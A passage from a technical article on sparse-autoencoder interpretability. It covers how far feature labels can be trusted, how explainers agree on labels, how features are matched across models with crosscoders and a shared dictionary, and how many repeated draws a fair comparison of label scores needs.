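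Some of the misses also don't show that a label failed to carry over to Serbian. Karne examined 60 of them by hand. The label fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was present, even partly, in only 58% of the missed sentences. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, and inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Going by the label, the feature should have been inactive on both, so the label was already wrong in English and the Serbian result happened to match it.

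The 58% is uncertain because it comes from one annotator and 60 cases, and its 95% interval runs from 46% to 70%. We also can't simply subtract the other 42% from the Serbian miss rates, because Karne didn't check the English and Russian misses in the same way. The difference between the two scripts is easier to interpret, because the sentences mean exactly the same thing in both scripts, whether or not the label describes that meaning.

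### What agreement among explainers proves

Another possible check on a label is whether several explainers agree on it. Kim and colleagues use this check in DECODE, a visual tool that helps people find out why a label fails. They tried the tool on all 16,384 features of one Gemma 2 9B SAE. Each feature had labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each label had fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

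To measure agreement, they split the labels into phrases and group phrases with similar meanings:

agreement = ⅓ Σ Wₖ (nₖ − 1)/2

Here nₖ is the number of explainers with a phrase in group k. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, split evenly among its phrases, and Wₖ is the total weight of the phrases in group k. If all three explainers write "banking", agreement is 1. If two write "banking" and one writes "rivers", the first group contributes 2 × ½ = 1 and the second contributes 0, so agreement is ⅓.

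Three interpretability researchers then used DECODE to sort the features into five categories. Each assigned a final category to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and classifiers trained on their decisions sorted most of the rest.

| Category | Meaning | Features per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | the labels match the pattern in the examples | 7,319 to 8,403 |
| Noisy activation | the examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 to 7,613 |
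| Missed syntax | the labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70 to 1,187 |
| Missed context | the labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | 243 to 731 |
| Incoherent splitting | two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 18 to 57 |

All three researchers put about half the features in the well-explained category and attributed most failures to the SAE, not the explainers. These counts are rough because they depend heavily on the classifiers. Kim and colleagues checked 233 features against a reference set that one author had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They used macro-F1, which gives rare and common categories equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The researchers' manual decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifiers scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contains many difficult cases, so the classifiers may do better on the remaining features.

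Each researcher's full results scored between 0.37 and 0.41, and combining all three researchers' decisions raised the score to 0.62. But at least one of them had manually sorted every feature in the reference set, so this figure is weak evidence about the other 16,000. A simple rule based on scores and similarity thresholds reached 0.36. It recognised only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well-explained, whereas the researchers recognised 67% to 87%.

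Even a well-explained feature may not respond to everything its label covers. The researchers saw 20 stored examples per feature and couldn't enter their own text, though one of them asked to. One feature, for example, was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activated a second feature. The label "words beginning with 'sta'" would fit all of the first feature's examples but wrongly include "state", a very common word.

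Agreement among explainers doesn't rule out a shared error. Suppose three explainers each give too broad a label to 20% of features. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only 0.2³ = 0.8% of features. But if the labels are too broad because all the examples are in English, the explainers could all be wrong on the same 20%. In Karne's study, Claude and Gemini both labeled one feature "diseases and conditions", but the feature did not activate on a Serbian sentence about infectious diseases.

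Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may share biases, and use the scores as a second check. But Llama wrote one of the three labels and was also the scorer, and new test passages from the same corpus won't reveal where a label fails on kinds of text the corpus lacks. Agreement among the labels therefore mainly shows that a label doesn't depend on one explainer's biases.

Agreement among explainers can also influence human reviewers. One of the three researchers read the explainers' shared phrases before the examples, and later changed the ratings of three features from "needs revision" to "well-explained". Kim and colleagues attribute the changes to anchoring, and recommend that reviewers look for a pattern in the examples first.

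### Identical labels in differently trained models

Two features can have the same label but respond to its subject in quite different text, especially if their models were trained on different mixes of languages.

Take two hypothetical developers, A and B. A trained its model mostly on English, and B used a more even mix of languages. Each publishes a feature labelled "deception", which its explainer wrote from English examples, and both labels score 0.85 on English test passages. An examiner translates the same deceptive messages into other languages and counts how many activate each feature:

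| Language of the messages | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 90% |
| Russian | 85% | 89% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic | 65% | 88% |

The labels and scores don't show the difference in the last row. If the examiner used these features to look for deception in Serbian, A's would miss 35% of the messages and B's would miss 12%.

Karne's results make a gap like this plausible, but nobody has measured one between two developers' models. Karne tested labels only on Gemma, and the Llama experiment compared sets of features without checking their labels. A gap could also come from the SAEs. If A's SAE was trained on little Serbian text, it might have learned a feature that works best in English even though A's model represents deception similarly in both languages.

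A miss also doesn't show that the model failed to detect the subject. As Karne points out, a more general feature may be active in place of the labelled one. In the example, a broader dishonesty feature might be active in A's model on Serbian text. The examiner could then correctly conclude that the two "deception" features have different ranges, but not that A's model can't detect deception in Serbian.

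## Establishing that two models share a feature

To show that two developers' features match, an examiner has to compare their activations or effects, because identical labels aren't enough. The examiner also needs to know how much agreement to expect. Two SAEs trained on the same model provide a control, because both receive the same model activations and any difference between their dictionaries comes from the SAEs.

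### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features reappeared under a different seed. They also found differences between seeds at other layers, in two other models and with several SAE designs. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active per token, depended more on the seed than SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty, even at similar sparsity. They conclude that the features an SAE finds are one useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

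The 30% depends on what counts as the same feature. Researchers usually pair features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose each dictionary has two features, with these cosine similarities:

| | Feature C | Feature D |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Feature B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing A with C and B with D gives a total of 1.00, while pairing A with D and B with C gives 1.65. The algorithm chooses the second pairing, even though C is the closest feature to A. If both dictionaries are the same size, every feature gets a partner, even a poor one, so being paired is weak evidence that two features match.

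In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) follow Paulo and Belrose in running the matching algorithm twice, once on the encoder patterns and once on the decoder directions. They count a feature as shared if both runs give it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

They varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They trained the reference SAEs on 500 million tokens and the others on random samples 1%, 5% or 10% as large. The table shows the share of features that matched the reference.

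| Model | SAE design | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | standard (ReLU) | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | standard (ReLU) | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M | standard (ReLU) | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Qwen's BatchTopK SAE at 50 million tokens, it rises from 18% to 49% with a cut-off of 0.5, and to 73% with a cut-off of 0.3.

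Even these shares may overstate the overlap between two SAEs trained independently. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs, and in two of them the feature has the same index in both dictionaries. That would almost never happen by chance among at least 16,000 features, so the SAEs, though trained on different data, probably started from the same random weights.

Label scores don't reveal this disagreement. For Gemma's BatchTopK SAEs, the average label score on SAEBench differed by only 0.003 between 50 million and 500 million tokens, although fewer than a third of the features matched. Two developers could therefore report nearly equal scores for dictionaries with mostly different features.

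Paired features can also have different labels. In one moderately similar pair, the feature in the small-data SAE had a label about cancer and other medical topics, while the one in the reference had a label about mathematical expressions and code. In a closely aligned pair, both features had nearly the same label, about comparative adjectives and adverbs.

More data doesn't guarantee agreement either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two such SAEs converge on the same features if, among other conditions, the training objective has only one best dictionary and training finds it. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that real SAEs fail at least one of these conditions. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, though. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small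 subspaces that do reappear. Two dictionaries can therefore cover the same subspace of a model's activations with different directions, which a feature-by-feature comparison will count as a difference.

An unmatched feature is therefore weak evidence that two developers' models differ. If a feature in Google's model has no match in the dictionary for Meta's model, it might also have no match in a second dictionary for Google's model.

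### Why directions from two models can't be compared

The cosine test works only within one model. A feature's direction is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of the model's activations, and training does not give those coordinates the same order or meaning in different models.

Suppose a model has only two coordinates and its direction for contracts is (1, 0). If we swap the coordinates and rearrange the model's weights to fit, the model produces exactly the same text, but its direction for contracts is now (0, 1). The cosine similarity between the old and new directions is 0. Cosine similarity between features of two different models is therefore uninformative, whether it is 0 or high. Often we can't compute it at all, because the models have different numbers of coordinates. Gemma 3 1B has 1,152 at each layer of its residual stream, and Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048.

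Researchers compare properties that have the same form in both models, such as the features' labels, their activations on the same text, or their effects on the output. The table lists the main methods from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Matching labels | labels for both dictionaries | different features get the same words, or one feature gets different words |
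| Correlating activations | activations of both models on the same text | dictionaries divide subjects differently, or the text doesn't separate two subjects |
| Training one dictionary for both models | the same activations, in much larger numbers | training creates some of the agreement |
| Comparing effects | permission to change activations while both models run | effects are too weak to see, or so strong that the text breaks down |

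### Matching labels by their wording

The method that takes the least work is to embed all the labels and look for the closest pairs. In the first version of their paper, from 2024, Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs at different layers of Gemma 2 9B, where every layer adds to the same residual stream, so directions can be compared. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features by decoder direction rather than by label, then measured how similar the paired features' labels were.

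Labels from neighbouring layers agreed more for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on MLP outputs, as expected, since each layer changes the stream only a little. The comparison was also a check on the pipeline, because very different labels for nearly the same feature would have suggested noisy labelling. Paulo and colleagues suggested that the same algorithm could align SAEs from entirely different architectures, given a suitable measure of similarity, but left this to later work.

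When two models come from different developers, researchers can't match their features by direction and have to rely on labels alone. The wording of the labels is a poor guide to whether two features match, and van der Ben and colleagues found that scores can be unstable even when labels are similar.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct test in *SharedSAE*. They trained a single dictionary for four models, so feature 6418 is the same entry in all of them. They then wrote separate labels for each model, using that model's strongest examples. Feature 6418 was labeled "handheld gps usage" from OLMo 2's examples and "word-initial 'a' or 'the'" from Llama 3.2's, so someone who searched Llama's labels for GPS would not find it.

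The opposite error appears in the same list. Three of the nine printed features are labelled "word-initial uppercase fragment" when the examples come from Gemma 3, but one of those three is labelled "possessive form" when the examples come from Qwen and OLMo. Matching on the words "uppercase fragment" could therefore pair two quite different features. Nine printed features are not enough to establish how often either error happens.

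### Correlating activations on the same text

A better method is to run the same text through both models and check whether the two features are active in the same places. The features must be compared at positions where both models have processed the same text, but the models' tokenizers may end tokens in different places. One may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9".

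Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, solved this for two models, and Ognev and colleagues extended the method to any number:

1. Compare the next token from each model. If the tokens stand for the same text, they form an aligned position.
2. If they don't, add one more token to the model whose text is currently shortest, and repeat until all the models have covered the same text.
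3. Record each model's activations at the last token of its stretch, where it has read all the text in question.

In the example, the stretch is one token in the first model and two in the second, and both activations come from the token that completes the year.

Aligning text across the four models rarely caused trouble. About 93% of the positions matched token for token, and only nine of roughly 11,500 pieces of text failed to align fully. Seven of the nine failed on words in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao, and the other two on long strings of digits. The corpus was English, so an examiner comparing models in Khmer would probably lose much more text.

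#### Two labels that mislead

With the positions aligned, researchers compute the Pearson correlation between the two features' activations, including the positions where one or both are zero. For features that are either off or on at a fixed strength, the formula becomes

r = (s − pq) / √( p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) )

Here p is the share of positions where the first feature is active, q is the share where the second is active, and s is the share where both are active. If the features are unrelated, s is about pq and the correlation is about 0.

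This example uses four invented features, two from each of two models, and 2,000 aligned positions. Each feature is active on 100 of those positions, so p and q are both 0.05.

In the first pair, both features are labelled "legal contracts". Model A's feature is active mainly on the names of the parties, such as "the Lessee", and model B's mainly on obligations, such as "shall pay". They are active together on only 24 positions:

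r = (0.012 − 0.0025) / 0.0475 = 0.2

In the second pair, model A's feature is labelled "expiry dates in leases" and model B's "years in biographies". Both respond to years, but their explainers saw examples from different corpora. They are active together on 81 positions:

r = (0.0405 − 0.0025) / 0.0475 = 0.8

A search for matching labels would return the first pair and miss the second. The correlations show that the second pair is the better match, at least on this text.

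Correlations can also mislead, depending on the unit of comparison and the choice of text. If the examiner compared whole passages instead of tokens, the first pair would correlate much more strongly, because parties and obligations appear in the same contracts. In a corpus of only leases, a feature for contracts and a feature for formal English might be active on nearly the same tokens, and the examiner would need other kinds of text to tell them apart.

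The correlation is also lower when the two dictionaries divide a subject differently. Suppose model A has a feature for years that is active on 100 positions, and model B has a single broad feature for dates that is active on those 100 and 300 others. The correlation is 0.46, even though B's feature is active wherever A's is. Such cases are likely when one SAE is wider than the other.

#### What matching separate dictionaries finds

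In 2024, Lan, Torr and colleagues matched features across models by their activations. According to Ognev and colleagues, this kind of matching required models with the same tokenizer and paired only a minority of features. But Ghosh and colleagues report that the same work also found that the features of different models covered similar spaces.

Ognev and colleagues repeated this kind of matching for their four models, with a separate SAE for each. They matched each feature to the most correlated feature in another model's SAE and allowed several features to share the same match, which favours high correlations.

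| What they matched | Median best correlation |
|---|---|
| Raw coordinates of different models, without any SAE | 0.14 |
| Features from SAEs of different models | 0.45 |
| Features from two SAEs of the same model, with different seeds | 0.77 |

The last row is the control for the middle one. Matching reaches only 0.77 even within a single model, so part of the shortfall between models comes from the SAEs. The further drop to 0.45 is some evidence that the models differ, or at least that their SAEs learned different things. But the control used only one pair of SAEs on one Qwen model, and other models might have a different ceiling.

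### One dictionary for two models

Researchers can avoid matching separate dictionaries by training a crosscoder, an SAE with one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a single activation but two directions, one in each model, and training adjusts the features to reconstruct both models' activations.

Until 2026, researchers had shown that crosscoders were useful in practice only for comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to apply them to models with different architectures. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and gpt-oss-20b with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. They trained the Llama–Qwen crosscoder, which had 131,072 features, on data from 100 million aligned positions in the middle layers.

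To see which model a feature belongs to, they compare the lengths of its two directions:

R = ‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖)

Here a is the feature's direction in model A, b is its direction in model B, and the bars denote length. If the lengths are 3 and 1, R is 0.75, so the feature contributes mostly to model A. A value of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both models, and 1 means it belongs to A alone.

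Standard crosscoders favour shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the error twice. Among the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama, the average R was only 0.89, so even these helped somewhat to reconstruct Qwen. A high count of shared features is therefore partly due to the method.

Jiralerspong and Bricken corrected for this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. A reserved feature has no direction in the other model. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this design found more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did. It also raised more false alarms, including shared concepts that it classed as exclusive.

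The researchers accept false differences in safety audits, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one. False differences can mislead an examiner who wants to know whether two models share a feature, because a feature classed as exclusive to one model may have a counterpart in the part reserved for the other. The researchers also choose the size of the reserved part, which was 5% in the main Llama–Qwen comparison, so the number of exclusive features doesn't measure how different the models are.

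Some of the differences it found were nevertheless specific and checkable. One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one exclusive to Llama controlled claims of American superiority. A standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Qwen feature, and that version was less clearly confined to Qwen.

### SharedSAE: one dictionary for four models

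Ognev and colleagues wanted a dictionary that researchers could label once and use with any one of several models. They trained it on four models with between one and two billion parameters each: Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B. The dictionary has 32,768 features, with 128 active per token. The training text was 3.9 million aligned positions from English educational web pages.

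#### How the models agree on active features

Each model has its own encoder and decoder. At every position, each encoder gives a list of activations for all 32,768 features. Training then selects one set of 128 features for all four models:

selected features = the 128 largest entries of Σ a / ‖a‖

Here a is one model's vector of activations, and dividing by its norm ‖a‖ gives each model equal weight. Without this step, the model with the largest activations would almost entirely determine the result, because typical activation sizes differ between these models by a factor of about a thousand.

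Suppose there are two models and three features, and only one feature can be active. The first model's activations are (3, 4, 0) and the second's are (0, 600, 800). Their sum is (3, 604, 800), so the third feature has the largest total and becomes the active one, although the first model doesn't use it. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length, 5 and 1,000, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). These add up to (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), so the active feature is now the second, which both models use.

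Each model keeps its own activation strengths for the selected features. The decoders are trained to reconstruct each model's activations both from its own features and from those of each other model. Half of the time, the features are selected using only one randomly chosen model. This prepares the SAE for normal use, when only one model runs.

#### How well it works

The shared SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as separate SAEs did. When each model selected its own features, the shared SAE explained 80.3% of the variance in activations on average, which is 96.6% of the 83.1% that separate SAEs explained. When a model's activations were replaced with the shared SAE's reconstruction, its next-token predictions were only slightly worse than with a separate SAE.

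The features also agreed much better across models than matched features from separate SAEs did. All results below are for models that select their features on their own.

| Measure | SharedSAE | Separate SAEs, matched |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation between models | 0.785 | 0.428 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 86% | 35% |
| Median overlap between two models' 50 strongest positions for a feature | 31.5 | 13.5 |

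The claim that SharedSAE's correlations are 1.8 times as high is based on the first row. The 0.428 comes from a larger sample of text than the 0.45 above. At a typical position, 59 of the 128 features each model selected were common to all four models.

#### How much of the agreement comes from training

The median of 0.785 is slightly higher than the 0.77 for two separate SAEs of the same Qwen model. Joint training removes the disagreement that comes from different seeds and also pushes the features towards agreement, so the higher median doesn't show that Llama resembles Gemma more than Qwen resembles itself.

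Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this objection. Their training directly rewards two of the three properties they later measure, namely selecting the same features and giving them related activations. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, they removed the reward for reconstructing one model's activations from another's. The median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the overlap between strongest positions fell from 20 to 10 out of 50. That reward accounts for a good part of the agreement, and the remaining correlation of 0.70 still comes from encoders trained with joint feature selection.

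SPARC, an older shared dictionary, shows how misleading joint selection can be. Its median correlation was 0.94 when all four models selected features together but 0 when each model selected alone. Most of that drop came from rarely used features, and a core of frequently used features still agreed well. SharedSAE's median fell only from 0.90 to 0.785, so its agreement doesn't depend on making the models use the same features during the test. Its agreement also stayed fairly high on Wikipedia, which was not part of the training text, with a median of 0.72.

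According to Ognev and colleagues, the objection doesn't apply to one test, which is attaching new models. They froze the dictionary and its labels, and trained only an encoder and a decoder for each new model.

| New model | Explained variance, relative to its own SAE |
|---|---|
| Each of the four original models, left out in turn | 98% on average |
| Qwen3.5 2B, with a partly different architecture | 97% |
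| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 101% |
| Tencent's Hunyuan 1.8B | 101% |

Models that were left out in turn and attached later had a median correlation of 0.785 with the others, the same as models included from the start. Attaching each one took less than an hour on one graphics processor, so reusing a dictionary takes much less time than labelling a new one.

But the objection still applies in part. For half of the training steps, the new encoder learns with features that the original models selected, so it is still learning to fit their dictionary. The result shows that a simple linear readout of the new model's activations can predict where the old features are active, but not that an SAE trained only on the new model would find the same features.

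Some of the agreement could also come from the text. A feature that follows one word will correlate across any models given the same sentence, and Heap and colleagues found such features even in networks with random weights. Single words can't explain most of the agreement in SharedSAE, because fewer than 2% of its features were single-token detectors. Training a shared dictionary on randomised copies of the four models would give a better baseline.

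The same doubt applies to differences between models. Ognev and colleagues rechecked the features that only one model seemed to use, and found that just 24 of the 32,768 responded in one model alone, 21 of them in Gemma. Their dictionary was trained for agreement, which makes it poorly suited to finding differences, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken's design found several clear ones between larger models.

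Most of these results come from a late layer of each model. In a smaller run at about half depth, the shared SAE still explained 92% to 96% as much variance as separate SAEs. The tests covered only small models, mostly without further training as assistants, and only in English. Shared dictionaries may work less well for the large models that an examiner would care about.

#### Reusing one label for four models

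To test whether labels carry over between models, Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 features and wrote one label for each, using examples selected using all four models together. They scored the labels in each model with FADE's four measures. They then compared only labels with a clarity of at least 0.9, meaning that text written from the label reliably activated the feature.

Only 10.6% of label-model pairs reached the threshold, compared with 4% to 10% for separate SAEs. For the transfer test, the researchers kept the 17.2% of labels that passed in at least one of the four models. Across all four models, these labels averaged 0.85 for clarity, 0.57 for responsiveness and 0.40 for purity.

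A threshold makes sense because a label that is wrong in one model can't show whether good labels also fit other models. But it limits the test to about 17 features, which are probably the easiest to describe. The average also includes the model in which the label passed the threshold, where clarity is at least 0.9 by definition.

The two pass rates allow a stricter reading. If both cover the same labels, a label that passed in one model passed in an average of

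4 × 10.6% / 17.2% ≈ 2.5

of the four models. Leaving out the first model, it passed in about half of the other three. A clear label in one model is therefore a promising guess for the next, but someone still has to test it there.

Ognev and colleagues also compared scores without the threshold. Across the sampled features, a label's clarity in one model correlated at 0.93 with its clarity in another, and the correlations for responsiveness and purity were 0.92. Labels therefore tend to score well or badly in all the models together. This doesn't show that most labels are good, because a label that scores badly in all four models also raises the correlation.

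In a further test, the researchers labeled each feature in each of the four models without looking at the other labels, then compared them. For 88 of 90 features, all four labels named the same concept. However, the researchers had chosen most of the candidates for broad use and high correlation across models, so the result applies to features that already look shared. Labels for a random feature may differ much more, as in the GPS example.

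### Comparing effects

To test whether two features also have the same function, researchers change the activations of both and compare what the models write.

One way is to translate a direction from one model to the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without a crosscoder. They looked for the shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it, and averaged the same features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity:

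v = Σ wᵢ bᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here bᵢ is feature i's direction in Qwen, and wᵢ is the cosine similarity between the feature's direction in Llama and the sycophancy direction. Adding v to Qwen's activations made its answers sycophantic in much the same way. No single feature was very close to the sycophancy direction (the highest similarity was 0.38), so the test depended on several features matching across the two models. The result therefore supports the shared dictionary as a whole more than any one match within it.

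They also tested single features without relying on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's direction. They then strengthened the original feature in one model and the translated direction in the other, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the resulting texts were, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus the rating, so a feature with identical effects in both models scores 1.

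Many features that the standard crosscoder had ranked as most exclusive had an exclusivity score of 1. A feature's two directions can therefore differ in length even when its effects are the same in both models. A high exclusivity score is harder to interpret, because the other model may lack the feature or the linear map may have translated it badly. The researchers tested only features with clear effects on the text, so the test gives little evidence about the rest.

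In one of two comparisons of effects in SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues strengthened each of 280 selected features in all four models and listed the 30 tokens that the feature promoted most in each model. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched features. This overlap understates the agreement because it counts only identical strings. For example, a feature for geology promoted "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

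They then steered each model with 12 labelled features and had language models judge the texts without knowing which were steered. At a moderate strength, the share of texts that expressed the labelled concept rose by 0.16 to 0.22, depending on the model, with little loss of coherence. Doubling the strength raised the gain to between 0.30 and 0.42 but made the texts clearly less coherent. Steering with random features at the same strength changed the share by no more than 0.04.

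Steering with features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, had no visible effect on any of the four models at any strength. Steering therefore can't establish whether two such features have the same function, even if their activations match perfectly.

Across features, the effects agreed less than the activations did. Arad and colleagues' input and output scores correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48 between models. Faithfulness, the FADE measure of a feature's effect on the output, correlated at 0.37, compared with 0.92 or more for the three measures based on activating text. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim only partial agreement in function. To establish that two particular features have the same function, an examiner has to intervene on both, because good agreement among other features in the dictionary is weak evidence about those two.

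## Running a comparison between two models

Comparing two features takes a few dozen calls to a language model, plus training an extra SAE if the comparison includes every control. Most of the work is ruling out other explanations for a match or a gap. The table lists the steps in order. Its last column gives the weaker claim that researchers are limited to if they skip a step, so readers can also use the table to check someone else's comparison.

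| Step | What failure looks like | What can still be claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | "Both models represent contracts" could refer to labels, scores or functions | Each dictionary has a feature with this label |
| 2. Fix the text, windows, explainer, scorer and metric | The scores come from different tests, or nobody recorded the settings | Within each model, some labels score higher than others |
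| 3. Relabel both features | The new label means something different from the stored one | The stored label fits the examples behind it |
| 4. Repeat the draws | The gap is smaller than about two standard errors | Both labels beat guessing, but their order is unknown |
| 5. Try shuffled labels and explanation-free rules | Either scores about as high as the real label | The label may be right, but its score isn't evidence for it |
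| 6. Train a second SAE on the same model | Two SAEs for one model differ as much as the two models do | These two dictionaries differ |
| 7. Match features by activation | No feature in the other dictionary correlates well | The other dictionary has no single close counterpart |
| 8. Test the labels on new text | A feature is inactive on text that fits its label | The match holds for the kinds of text tested |
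| 9. Report the settings | Nobody else could repeat the test | One team observed this result once |

### Fixing the claim and the test

Suppose models A and B each have a feature labelled "legal contracts", with a detection score of 0.84 in A and 0.76 in B. An examiner wants to test whether A's label describes its feature better than B's label does.

The examiner should decide in advance which result would count against the claim. Chen did this before testing whether centred windows change the ranking of features.

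Both models should process the same passages. A 32-token window can hold more text in one model than in the other, so the examiner should set window length in words or characters. Chen recommends cutting windows at random offsets and including the beginning-of-sequence token. The test should exclude the passages that the explainer reads.

The threshold for counting a feature as active also has to suit the scale of each model's activations. Van der Ben and colleagues set it at 0.1 for Pythia and 100 for Apertus, because activations are typically in single digits in Pythia and in the hundreds or thousands in Apertus. A threshold relative to each feature's maximum activation avoids the need to choose a separate value for each model.

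An average score also depends on how many features the test can cover. To get about 250 active features from each dictionary, van der Ben and colleagues sampled 300 features from the Pythia dictionary and 2,000 from the Apertus dictionary. On the Pile, 258 of the Pythia features (86%) and 244 of the Apertus features (12%) were active. The Apertus average therefore leaves out most of that dictionary, at least with a text sample this small.

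The examiner then generates new labels for both features using the same explainer, prompt and length limit. The length limit can affect two models differently. When van der Ben and colleagues restricted labels to ten words, simulation scores fell on Apertus but hardly changed on Pythia. For open models, Neuronpedia offers exports and an API, and since August 2026 it has also offered interp-engine, a standardised program for running models.

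### How many draws are enough

Suppose that A's and B's scores each have a standard deviation of 0.07 across draws. A test with 32 passages would produce about that much variation from the choice of passages alone, since √(0.8 × 0.2 / 32) = 0.07 for a scorer that is right 80% of the time. If the examiner averages *n* independent draws for each feature, the standard error of the difference is

SE = 0.07 × √(2/n)

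| Draws per feature | Standard error | Gap of 0.08 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.035 | 2.3 |

If two labels score 0.84 and 0.76 on one draw each, the gap doesn't show that one label is better. If the averages are still 0.84 and 0.76 after eight draws each, chance is a less likely explanation. But the evidence is modest, because the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.005 to 0.155. Someone who tested 20 pairs of equally good labels this way would expect about one gap this large.

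Each draw should include a new label as well as new test passages. A larger test with a single label would reduce the noise from the passages, but it wouldn't show how much the label depends on the examples the explainer happened to read.

The value of 0.07 is for a single feature. Averages over hundreds of features vary much less, and van der Ben and colleagues' mean detection scores on Pythia differed by less than 0.02 between draws. Adding more draws does little to make such averages more precise. Their main uncertainty comes from choices that stay the same across draws, such as the corpus.

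Repeating draws takes fairly little time. Van der Ben and colleagues' experiment with five draws took 5,970 calls and about six hours for 239 Pythia features. That is about five calls per feature per draw, which fits one call for the label and one for each of the four metrics. With detection as the only metric, each feature would need two calls per draw, so eight draws would take 32 calls for our two features. For 250 features in each model, they would take 8,000 calls, or about eight hours at the same speed.

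### The stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check for whether a pipeline's scores are stable enough to interpret. Researchers run the pipeline several times and change one factor between runs. The draw is the default factor, because it is the cheapest to repeat and often the least stable. They then compute two numbers:

- **Intraclass correlation (ICC):** at least 0.5. Below that, the scores are unreliable across runs.
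- **Top-*k* overlap:** at least twice the overlap expected by chance. Below that, the selection of top features is close to random.

If a metric fails either test, van der Ben and colleagues advise against using it to make claims across papers unless the methods are standardised, or at least advise caution. They describe passing both tests as a minimum condition for a reliable comparison.

The thresholds are lenient. An ICC of 0.5 passes, even though half the variance in scores is then noise. With 250 features, two top-ten lists pass even if they share only one feature.

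Even so, detection fails the check across draws on both of their models, with ICCs of 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. Averaging over draws helps. If the noise is independent between draws, the ICC of an average over *n* draws is

ICCₙ = n · ICC / (1 + (n − 1) · ICC)

By this formula, reaching 0.5 would take an average over five draws on Pythia and 14 on Apertus. An examiner who cannot run that many draws can still compare the models' average scores, but shouldn't rank individual features.

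The ICC check applies to each model separately, because an ICC requires repeated scores for the same feature and features in two dictionaries aren't matched. Both models can therefore pass the check even if their scores are on different scales.

### When the gap survives the draws

The first control after repeated draws is a shuffled label. Chen counts a score as evidence about a label only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items and shuffling the label brings it down to that rule's level or below. If shuffled labels score 0.51 for A and 0.50 for B, the real labels clearly matter. Detection passages have no marks that could reveal the answer, but the examiner should still check for simpler cues, such as a difference in length between activating and non-activating passages.

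The gap could still come from the negatives (the non-activating passages). Each feature has its own set, so the two tests can differ even when they use the same corpus. Suppose B's feature is active on leases and supply agreements but not on employment contracts. Some employment contracts then end up among B's negatives, and the scorer wrongly accepts them because they fit the label. The scorer recognises 80% of the activating passages for both features, but it rejects 88% of A's negatives and only 72% of B's:

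A: ½ (0.80 + 0.88) = 0.84

B: ½ (0.80 + 0.72) = 0.76

If the examiner uses one shared list of passages that activate neither feature, the scorer might reject 88% of them under both labels, and the gap would disappear. The original gap did show that B's label is too broad, but the size of the gap depended on how many employment contracts the corpus contained. The examiner should report both results, and can claim only that B's label covers a kind of contract that doesn't activate its feature.

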